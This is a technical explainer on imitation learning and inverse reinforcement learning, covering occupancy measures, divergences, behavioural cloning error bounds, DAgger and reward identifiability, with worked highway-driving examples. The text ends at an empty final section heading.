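# Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning, from matching features to minimising divergences

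## Learning from demonstrations when no reward is given

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave from recordings of an expert at work. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer from the same recordings what the expert was trying to achieve. Both developed alongside reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Reinforcement learning works only if somebody supplies that reward, but for many tasks nobody can write it down, not even people who perform the task well every day.

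Driving is the standard example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed what a driver on a highway trades off: keeping a safe following distance, driving at a reasonable speed, staying clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A reward for driving needs a weight for each of these. Although both men could drive, neither believed he could confidently specify the weights for "driving well". They conceded in a footnote that the true reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as the driver's personal happiness. But happiness is hard to express as a function of things a program can observe. In practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

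*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) repeats this complaint and adds two more: a learner can exploit a badly written reward in ways its designer never wanted, and learning by trial and error is costly or dangerous on a robot that works near people. Showing the robot what to do is often easier and safer. Because traffic is different on every trip, the learner has to extract something from the demonstrations that still applies in new traffic, rather than just replay them.

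### States, actions and value

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$ (the dynamics, or transitions), a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had five actions. Three steered the car smoothly into one of the lanes, and two took it off the road on the left or the right. Everything that follows starts from an MDP without the reward.

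A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. The expert's policy is $\pi_E$, and demonstrations are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. The learner has a finite number of demonstrations and no direct access to $\pi_E$.

The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

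With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and if no single reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. Some authors drop the discount and add up rewards over a fixed number of steps $H$, the horizon. A discounted problem also has an effective horizon. Abbeel and Ng cut trajectories off after $\log_\gamma(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$ steps, which changes the value by at most $\epsilon$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 688 steps, or a little over a minute at their simulator's ten steps a second.

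### Value as an average over occupancy

The definition of value runs along time. A second way of computing it runs over places: count how often the policy visits each state-action pair, then multiply by what the pair pays. The count is the occupancy measure,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi),$$

and $\rho_E$ is the expert's. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to 1, so that $\rho_\pi$ is a probability distribution. Conventions differ on this. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, leave the factor out, while *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) defines both versions. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers a helpful picture of the normalised one: suppose the trip ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The occupancy measure is then the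 distribution of state-action pairs over trips of this random length.

Suppose a driver starts in the middle lane, moves right after one step and stays there permanently. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the middle lane has occupancy 0.1 and the right lane 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the occupancies are 0.01 and 0.99. The larger the discount factor, the less the starting point matters. *Linear Programming*, a set of lecture slides (Cevher, 2025), illustrates this effect on a grid of states.

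The link to value takes three lines, which Cevher's slides also spell out. At time $t$ the expected reward is $\sum_{s,a} \Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a)\, r(s,a)$. Multiply by $\gamma^t$, add over all $t$, and swap the order of the two sums, so that each $r(s,a)$ stands in front of $\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)$. That inner sum is the occupancy measure without its normalising factor. Hence

$$V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

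We can check the formula with the lane-changing driver. Suppose the right lane gives a reward of 1 per step and the other lanes give 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Summing the discounted rewards over time gives $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, which matches the formula's $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$.

Now subtract the learner's value from the expert's:

$$V(\pi_E) - V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a).$$

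The reward is the only thing the learner does not know, and in this identity it only multiplies the difference between the two occupancy measures. If that difference is zero everywhere, the learner does exactly as well as the expert under any reward. If it is small, the learner does nearly as well under every reward of bounded size, and *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation* (2020) uses this argument to justify its training objective. A learner can therefore aim for the expert's performance without estimating the expert's reward. The identity assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the reward depends on the history of the trip, the state must include that history.

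Ho and Ermon rely on an earlier theorem that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. The policy can be recovered from its occupancy measure as $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')$. At a state the policy never reaches, this is zero divided by zero, and the policy can be anything. Value is a non-convex function of the policy but a linear function of the occupancy measure. The valid occupancy measures are the non-negative solutions of a set of linear equations, one per state, each requiring that the expected discounted visits to the state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from the previous step. Finding the best policy for a known reward is therefore a linear program. Abbeel and Ng suggested in their closing paragraphs that apprenticeship learning might one day use linear programming in this way.

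### Copying, matching, explaining

People who say "imitation" may want any of three things.

Behavioural cloning trains the learner to copy the expert's actions. It treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer, and fits a policy by supervised learning. It needs only demonstrations that include the actions. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing some expert routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no data on what to do at a junction the expert never visited.

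Another goal is for the learner to do about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward. This is apprenticeship learning in the narrow sense, although the general overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term for all imitation learning. Comparing $\rho_\pi$ with $\rho_E$ requires finding out where the learner's own policy leads, which takes known dynamics, a simulator, or permission to act in the real environment. Abbeel and Ng assumed a solver that could return the best policy for any given reward. Their algorithm estimates rewards, but its guarantee holds even if none of its estimates is correct. Ho and Ermon's learner has no model of the dynamics. It is allowed to act in the environment but cannot get more data from the expert.

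The third aim is to recover the reward itself. IRL usually requires the same access as apprenticeship learning, because explaining a choice requires knowing where the alternatives would have led. Many different rewards also fit the same behaviour, and more data does not resolve this ambiguity. But a learned reward can carry over to new situations. In the city example, the robot might learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and apply that to streets absent from the recordings. Gammelli and colleagues add that the expert's reward may still describe the task for a machine whose body or capabilities differ from the expert's, even though the expert's policy may be wrong for it.

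Ho and Ermon argued that the third aim is often not worth pursuing if the goal is to act. A learned cost (a reward with its sign reversed) explains the expert's behaviour but does not specify how the learner should act, and extracting a policy from it takes a further round of reinforcement learning. Their objection is fair when the learner will work in the same conditions as the expert, but much weaker when the vehicle, the city or the dynamics will change.

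*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides methods into behavioural cloning and IRL, and advises choosing whichever describes the behaviour more compactly. Methods aimed at performance fit this division badly. The 2018 survey discusses Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, which trains a classifier to tell learner from expert, in its chapter on IRL, whereas *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) places adversarial methods alongside behavioural cloning and keeps IRL separate.

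*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared three learners on problems with finitely many states and a fixed horizon $H$. The first had only recordings of the expert. The second also knew the dynamics exactly. The third had no recordings in advance but could act in the environment and ask the expert what to do as it went. With a deterministic expert, no learner that queries the expert can improve on the worst-case guarantee that behavioural cloning achieves from recordings alone. Knowing the dynamics did help, cutting the worst-case shortfall by a factor of at least $\sqrt{H}$. These results concern the hardest problem of a given size, so querying the expert may still be very useful on an ordinary one.

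Performance under an unknown reward also cannot be measured. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, no true reward existed for the human demonstrations, so they could not use one to score the learned policies. They instead compared how often the teacher and learner collided, left the road and used each lane.

### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Turning that kind of comparison into an objective requires a single number for how far apart two distributions are. A divergence is a number that is zero when the distributions are equal and positive when they differ. It need not be symmetric, so the divergence from $p$ to $q$ can differ from the divergence from $q$ to $p$. Osa and colleagues write imitation learning in general as finding the policy that minimises some divergence $D(q,p)$ between the distribution $q$ that the expert induces and the distribution $p$ that the learner induces.

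The most common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of two distributions' probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. Swapping the distributions therefore inverts the ratio and changes whose behaviour supplies the weights.

A toy problem shows this. A driver picks one of three lanes at the start of a trip and keeps to it. There is only one state and one decision, so we can set $\gamma = 0$, and the occupancy measure is how often the driver picks each lane. The expert picks left, middle and right with frequencies (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and the learner currently picks them with frequencies (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The expert's frequencies are similar to those of the "nice" driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator, which were about 0.13, 0.20 and 0.60, with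 the remainder off the road on the right.

If the lanes pay (0, 0.5, 1), the expert's value is 0.8 and the learner's is 0.5. If only the right lane pays, the values are 0.7 and 0.3, and that gap of 0.4 is the largest that any reward between 0 and 1 can produce. If only the left lane pays, the learner comes out ahead. The KL divergence needs none of these rewards:

| Lane | Expert $\rho_E$ | Learner $\rho_\pi$ | Term in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E \,\Vert\, \rho_\pi)$ | Term in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi \,\Vert\, \rho_E)$ |
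|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1099 | 0.3296 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1386 | 0.2773 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5931 | −0.2542 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.3446 | 0.3527 |

The totals happen to be close, but the penalties come from different lanes. In the forward direction, with the expert first, nearly all the penalty comes from the right lane, which the learner uses too little. In the reverse direction, with the learner first, it comes from the left and middle lanes, which the learner uses too much.

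If the learner instead takes the right lane every time, the reverse divergence is $\ln(1/0.7) \approx 0.357$, barely different from before. The forward divergence is infinite, because the expert sometimes takes actions that this learner never takes. Under the reward (0, 0.5, 1), the same learner earns 1, more than the expert's 0.8. A policy close to the expert is therefore guaranteed to perform similarly, but a policy far from the expert can also do well.

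The direction of the divergence matters most when the learner's model is too simple to reproduce the expert. Suppose the expert passes a parked lorry on the left half the time and on the right the other half, but the learner can represent only a single bell-shaped distribution of steering angles. According to Osa and colleagues, minimising the forward divergence in such cases averages over the two modes, which here sends the car into the lorry, whereas minimising the reverse divergence settles on one side.

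The forward direction is nevertheless easier to minimise over a dataset, since this means making the recorded data as probable as possible under the learner's model. The reverse direction averages over the learner's own behaviour, which shifts with every update, and it requires the expert's probabilities, when the learner has only samples of the expert's behaviour. In the three-lane problem, copying the expert's choices and matching the expert's occupancy are the same task, but they differ once an action affects which state the driver faces next.

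## Copying the expert's actions and how errors accumulate

As a form of supervised learning, behavioural cloning needs a loss that measures how badly a policy fits the expert's recorded actions. If the set of actions is finite, the learner can look for the policy that disagrees with the expert on the smallest share of examples, which is the 0-1 loss. It can also minimise the log loss,

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi\big(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)}\big),$$

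where $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $H$ the number of steps in each. Minimising the log loss makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy. Either way, an ordinary classification or regression method does the work.

Dean Pomerleau built a driving system, ALVINN, this way in the late 1980s. It used a small neural network to turn coarse camera images into steering angles for Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicle. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simpler version, a linear regression that predicts a human player's steering from screenshots of a racing game. The kart soon leaves the road, even though a linear predictor is adequate for the task and the error on held-out recordings is close to the training error. Training on a very large set of recordings does not help.

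The cause is that the learner's actions determine its later inputs. An occupancy measure is a product of two factors,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s), \qquad \rho_E(s,a) = d_E(s)\,\pi_E(a \mid s),$$

where $d(s)$ is how often a policy visits state $s$, whatever it does there. Cloning brings $\pi(a \mid s)$ close to $\pi_E(a \mid s)$ on average over $d_E$, but the learner then has to act in states that occur with frequencies $d_\pi$. A kart that has drifted towards the edge receives images that are rare in the recordings, steers worse on them, and drifts further. This mismatch between training and test inputs is known as distribution shift, or covariate shift. It is still a practical concern: *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from October 2026, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success on the task, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot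 meets.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the loss in value that these errors can cause. Suppose the expert is deterministic, each episode lasts $H$ steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, with no discounting. Let the learner's error rate $\varepsilon$ be the probability, averaged over the states the expert visits, that the learner picks a different action from the expert. Then the learner's value is at most $H^2\varepsilon$ below the expert's.

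The proof compares two trips, in the spirit of an informal argument by Rajaraman and colleagues. Let expert and learner start in the same state and face the same chance events. Until their first disagreement they pass through the same states and collect the same rewards. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in the state the expert reaches at step $t$. The first disagreement then falls on step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. In the worst case the learner earns nothing from that step on, while the expert earns 1 per step, a loss of $H-t+1$. Adding over all steps gives

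$$V(\pi_E) - V(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t \;=\; H^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $H$ counts the opportunities to go wrong, and the other counts the steps that a single error can spoil.

Suppose the learner errs with probability 1% at each of 100 steps and never recovers. The expected number of lost steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.01 \times 0.99^{\,t-1} \times (101-t) \approx 37.2.$$

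If someone put the car back on course after every error, each error would lose one step, and the expected loss would be $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ step. The bound gives $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ steps, which is the whole trip, so it is uninformative at this error rate. The quadratic growth is easier to see with rarer errors. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps on a 100-step trip and about 18.8 on a 200-step trip, nearly four times as many.

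For small error rates, the bound is tight up to a constant factor, because in some problems a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ does lose that much. Ross and Bagnell gave one such problem, but Rajaraman and colleagues noticed that a learner loses nothing on it after cloning even one expert demonstration. The example therefore shows how badly a policy with a given error rate can perform, but not that cloning would produce such a policy.

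### Training on the learner's own mistakes

An error may affect only one step or the rest of the trip, depending on whether the expert could recover from it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the error rate $\varepsilon$ is measured on the states that the learner itself visits, the loss over $H$ steps is at most $uH\varepsilon$.

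This follows from comparing trips on which the learner drives the first $t$ steps and the expert drives the rest. The expert drives the whole trip when $t=0$, and the learner does when $t=H$. Moving the handover one step later replaces one expert action with a learner action, which raises the expected loss by at most $u$ times the probability that the two differ. Going from $t=0$ to $t=H$ takes $H$ such moves. If the expert can get back into lane within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only linearly with the length of the trip. If a wrong turn is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is quadratic again.

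To make few errors in the states it reaches, the learner needs to know what the expert would do there. Ross and Bagnell's first solution was to train a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from the expert's opening actions. It then drives for one step and hands over to the expert, whose next actions serve as training data for the second policy, and so on. Each policy trains on the states it will meet, but a long drive would need thousands of policies, trained one after another.

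DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a single policy over several rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the learner fits a policy to the recording.
2. The learner's current policy drives. In each state it visits, the expert supplies the action they would have taken, which the system records but does not carry out.
3. The learner adds these new examples to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole set.
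4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds, the learner keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert may also choose the action at a fraction of the steps, picked at random, so that a poor policy does not fill the dataset with states a better one would never reach. This fraction has to shrink towards zero over the rounds.

The guarantee comes from online learning, where a learner picks a policy each round and only then finds out its loss. A procedure has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues defined the loss in each round as the current policy's error on the states it visited itself. The best single policy has an average error of $\varepsilon_{\text{best}}$ on the states from all rounds. A no-regret learner's average loss approaches $\varepsilon_{\text{best}}$, and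 at least one of its policies does at least as well as the average. That policy has a low error on its own states, as the $uH\varepsilon$ bound requires. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, some policy in the sequence loses at most $uH\varepsilon_{\text{best}}$ plus a constant.

The proof requires a suitable loss, such as a strongly convex one. Neural networks do not generally provide this, although Bagnell reports that the method works remarkably well outside the proven cases. $\varepsilon_{\text{best}}$ can also be larger than the error rate of a cloned policy, because a single policy must agree with the expert on a much wider range of states. If no available policy can do that, the guarantee is weak.

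The original DAgger experiments trained linear controllers to play two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a human expert labelled one lap, about 1,000 examples, per round. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. With plain cloning it kept falling off however much data the learner had, three or four times a lap by Bagnell's account. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well in advance, so the recordings contained no example of Mario standing right next to one. DAgger's learner encountered such situations during training and eventually learned to escape them.

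The Mario expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so it could answer any number of queries. A human expert has to give steering angles while an unfinished policy is driving, so the vehicle does not respond to them. This can be expensive or unsafe, and it is impossible if only old recordings exist. Corrections also cannot supply information that the policy lacks. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned with DAgger to fly through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. It sometimes dodged one tree, lost sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding the next, because it had no memory of what had left its field of view.

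### How many demonstrations the worst case requires

The bounds so far assume a given error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues asked what loss is unavoidable with $N$ demonstrations, in a problem with $|\mathcal S|$ states where the expert may follow a different rule at each step. A cloned policy copies the expert in states that the demonstrations cover at the current step, and guesses in the others. They showed that the expected error rate from these guesses is at most a constant times $|\mathcal S|/N$. Substituting this into the quadratic bound gives a loss of order $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$ for a deterministic expert.

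No learner can improve on this rate in general. The proof uses a problem in which the expert's action always leads to a freshly drawn random state, and any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. Nearly all the states are rare, each with probability $1/(N+1)$. With $N = 1{,}000$ demonstrations and 100 rare states, the recordings for a given step have about a 37% chance of missing any particular rare state. The learner is therefore in an unrecorded state about 3.7% of the time, and if it guesses wrong there, it receives no reward for the rest of the trip.

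The same problem shows why being able to query the expert does not improve the worst case. If the learner tries a wrong action of its own, it lands in the dead end, where the expert's answers are useless. It therefore learns most by following the expert all the way, which produces an ordinary demonstration. In the terms of Ross and colleagues, $u$ is about $H$. In the racing game, by contrast, a driver near the edge of the track can steer back.

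MIMIC-MD, the algorithm Rajaraman and colleagues proposed for known dynamics, combines cloning with matching. It divides the demonstrations into two halves and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. For trips that pass through a state missing from that half, it uses the known dynamics to compute how often each candidate policy would visit each state-action pair, and chooses the policy whose frequencies are closest to those in the second half. The loss is at most of order $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/N$, and no learner can do better than $|\mathcal S|H/N$ even if it knows the dynamics. Restricting the matching to the rare uncovered trips preserves the $1/N$ rate, whereas matching frequencies over all trips would typically converge only at $1/\sqrt N$.

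### When the horizon drops out

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra showed that cloning with log loss can, under certain conditions, avoid any dependence on the horizon. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the argument. It compares the probabilities of whole trajectories $\tau$ under the expert, $P_E(\tau)$, and under the learner, $P_\pi(\tau)$, using the Hellinger distance

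$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(P_E, P_\pi) = \tfrac12 \sum_\tau \Big(\sqrt{P_E(\tau)} - \sqrt{P_\pi(\tau)}\Big)^2,$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no trajectory in common.

If the learner minimises the log loss over a finite class $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the squared Hellinger distance $D_{\mathrm H}^2$ is at most a constant times $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$. If the total reward of a trip also never exceeds $R$, the reward the learner loses relative to a deterministic expert is at most a constant times $R\,D_{\mathrm H}^2$. For a stochastic expert, it is at most a constant times $R\sqrt{D_{\mathrm H}^2} + R\,D_{\mathrm H}^2$. The horizon does not appear in any of these bounds.

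The deterministic case can be checked by hand. Let $p$ be the probability that a deterministic learner would disagree with the expert at least once during an expert trip. The learner's and expert's trajectory distributions differ only on this share of trips, and the Hellinger distance between them is exactly $p$. A policy with disagreement probability $p$ fits all $N$ recorded trips with probability $(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}$, so the chance that any policy at least this bad fits them all is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pN}$. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 recorded trips, $p$ is therefore below $\ln(10^8)/1000$, or 1.8%, at 99% confidence. The bound is the same for trips of 100 steps and 10,000 steps, because a longer trip offers more chances to err but its recording also contains more steps that can expose a wrong policy.

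This is consistent with the quadratic bound. The probability of at least one disagreement is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, so $p \le H\varepsilon$. If the reward at each step is at most 1, then $R = H$ and $Rp \le H^2\varepsilon$, which is Ross and Bagnell's bound. They took a per-step error rate as given, which provides little information about whether the errors occur on a few trips or on many. Foster, Block and Misra bounded the disagreement over whole trips directly from the data. In the driver example with independent 1% errors, $p$ is 63% and the expected loss is still 37 steps. If the only reward were 1 for arriving, the expected loss would be at most 0.63.

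How many factors of $H$ remain depends on the reward scale and on the policy class:

| Reward | Policies | Order of the loss, deterministic expert |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 per step | A separate rule for each step | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert H^2 \log\lvert\mathcal A\rvert / N$ |
| Up to 1 per step | One rule for all steps | $H \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / N$ |
| Up to 1 per trip | One rule for all steps | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / N$ |

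With $|\mathcal A|$ actions and a separate rule for each step, there are $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|H}$ deterministic policies. The logarithm of this number contributes the extra $H$, which gives the rate of Rajaraman and colleagues apart from the factor $\log|\mathcal A|$. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives the rate with a single factor of $H$, which slows to $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/N}$ when the expert is stochastic. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) states that this last factor disappears if the total cost per trip is controlled and parameters are shared across time steps. It also notes that cloning then matches the best worst-case rate of methods that query the expert.

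### Imperfect experts and continuous actions

In practice, learners that can query the expert often do better than cloning, and research since 2025 has examined the assumptions to explain why. One assumption is that the policy class contains the expert's policy. This can fail because a human demonstrator may see things that the robot's sensors miss, and then no policy available to the robot can reproduce the human's choices. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this situation, in which it matters more that interactive methods train on states the learner itself visits.

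Sriraman and colleagues instead dropped the assumption of clean demonstrations. Their expert makes a random substitute move with probability $\eta$ at each of $H$ steps, and the learner is judged against the expert's clean policy. From recordings alone, the number of demonstrations needed grows like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, even if the learner knows $\eta$ and the distribution of the noise. With 10% noise and 100 steps, only about one recording in 37,600 has no substituted moves. In the worst case, a single substitution takes the car somewhere irrelevant and makes the rest of the recording useless to the learner. A learner that drives itself and asks the noisy expert for labels avoids this, because a bad label does not move the car. The number of rounds it needs grows only with $H^2$. In a test on sums of 31 numbers modulo 7, with a 20% corruption rate, querying the expert beat cloning by a wide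 margin.

Robot actions, such as steering angles and joint torques, can take any value in a range, which creates a different difficulty. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner that fits a smooth function from noiseless samples. Its average distance from the true function shrinks like $1/N$, but its expected 0-1 loss stays at 1 because it almost never matches the exact value. In the notation above, $p$ is 1 from the start, so the Hellinger argument gives no guarantee. Rounding the actions to a finite set makes agreement possible again, but the rounding error can itself grow along the trip.

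With continuous actions, small deviations from the expert can compound even in stable systems. Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. They constructed problems of this kind in which the learner's loss is at least a constant times $1.05^H$ times its error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the number of steps. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result covers every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including IRL without further interaction, provided it returns a smooth policy that depends only on the current state and whose randomness does not vary with the state.

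Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would be a poor imitation. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore destabilises at least one of them. In their simulation of such a system, taking random actions and taking no action both led to smaller errors than every learned policy. The problem would disappear if the learner knew the dynamics, because it could then rule out destabilising policies, or if the demonstrations were spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. If the system is unstable without control, however, no algorithm that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

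*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies already common in robotics. One is to add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations show how the expert recovers from small deviations. This prevents errors from growing exponentially even if the uncontrolled system is unstable, as long as the expert stabilises it, and it doesn't require asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes. On a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, cloning with enough noise performed about as well as more elaborate iterative methods. This weakens part of the case for DAgger in continuous control, because the expert can supply in advance the recovery data that the learner lacked.

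The other remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and executes them without observing the state in between. Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable by itself. Many robots meet this condition because a low-level controller keeps them close to the position the policy commands.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes the success of chunking to predicting the expert's actions from past states, rather than to a shorter effective horizon. The common explanation is that chunking leaves fewer decisions per trip, and so fewer chances for errors to build up. The paper tested this against delayed policies, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an earlier state. They performed comparably to chunking, although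 they make just as many decisions as an ordinary policy. Chunked and delayed policies also share the same theoretical bound. The error of a policy that reacts to the current state can grow like $2^H$ over $H$ steps, whereas with chunks or delays of $k$ steps the growth is at most of order $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $H=100$ and $k=10$, that is about $10^{10}$ instead of $10^{30}$.

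## Why behaviour does not determine a reward

A reward, unlike a cloned policy, can still be useful after the road or the vehicle changes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to extract the expert's reward from observed behaviour. They began with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the dynamics and the expert's entire policy, and the expert makes no mistakes. Even in this case, infinitely many rewards make the expert's policy optimal.

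### The rewards that make a policy optimal

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. The expert's policy is deterministic, so the actions can be renumbered in each state to make the expert's choice always $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ gives the probabilities of the next state after action $a$. The value of the expert's policy from each state is the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows:

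$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

The policy is optimal exactly when no state offers a better first move than $a_1$. The reward in the current state is the same whatever the expert does, so only the expected value of the next state counts, and the requirement is $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$ in every entry. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

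$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every other action } a.$$

The reward $R=0$ always satisfies this condition, because the left side is then zero. So does any constant reward, because all states then have the same value and it makes no difference where an action leads. Under these rewards every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

Suppose a road has two lanes, and each action selects the car's lane for the next step. The expert always chooses the right lane. The condition then reduces to $V_{\text{right}} \ge V_{\text{left}}$. The expert moves to the right lane next from either lane, so the two values differ only in the immediate reward, and the condition becomes $R_{\text{right}} \ge R_{\text{left}}$. Rewards of 0 and 1 for left and right satisfy it, as do 0.9 and 1, or −1 and −0.5. Watching the driver for longer cannot narrow down the reward, since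 the learner already knows the whole policy.

Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences. A good reward should make the expert's action clearly better than the next best one, and it should be zero in most states. They chose the $R$ that maximises

$$\sum_s \min_{a\ne a_1}\Big[\big(P_{a_1}(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

where $P_a(s)$ is the row of $P_a$ for state $s$. The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and no entry may exceed $R_{\max}$ in size, since otherwise multiplying $R$ by a large number could increase the margin without limit. The first sum is the margin and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the sparsity penalty. The problem can be rewritten as a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly.

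In the two-lane example with $R_{\max}=1$, the margin is $2(R_{\text{right}}-R_{\text{left}})$. For any $\lambda$ below 2, the programme returns −1 for the left lane and 1 for the right, even if the driver's true rewards are 0.9 and 1. Above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the programme returns $R=0$. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) proved that such a threshold always exists and suggested setting $\lambda$ just below it to get the simplest useful reward. They solved the programme in 1.65 seconds on a 16 × 16 grid with a 10% chance that each move went in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and the best policy under it chose the same action as the expert in 94% of states. The method is less suited to an expert who pursues one goal after another, because there may be no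 single informative reward that makes such a policy optimal. The programme then tends to return zero, so Zhu and colleagues split the recording into segments and fitted a reward to each.

Two further versions do not require the problem to be small and fully known. With infinitely many states there are infinitely many constraints, so the learner checks a sample of them and considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. There may be no such reward that makes the expert exactly optimal, so the learner penalises a reward for violating a constraint instead of rejecting it.

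The version for recorded trajectories uses the fact that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, so is the value of any policy. The learner estimates how much of each feature a policy collects by averaging over trajectories. It chooses weights under which the expert does better than the policies tried so far, finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to those tried, and repeats. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the original proposal as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

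### Two rewards with the same best policy

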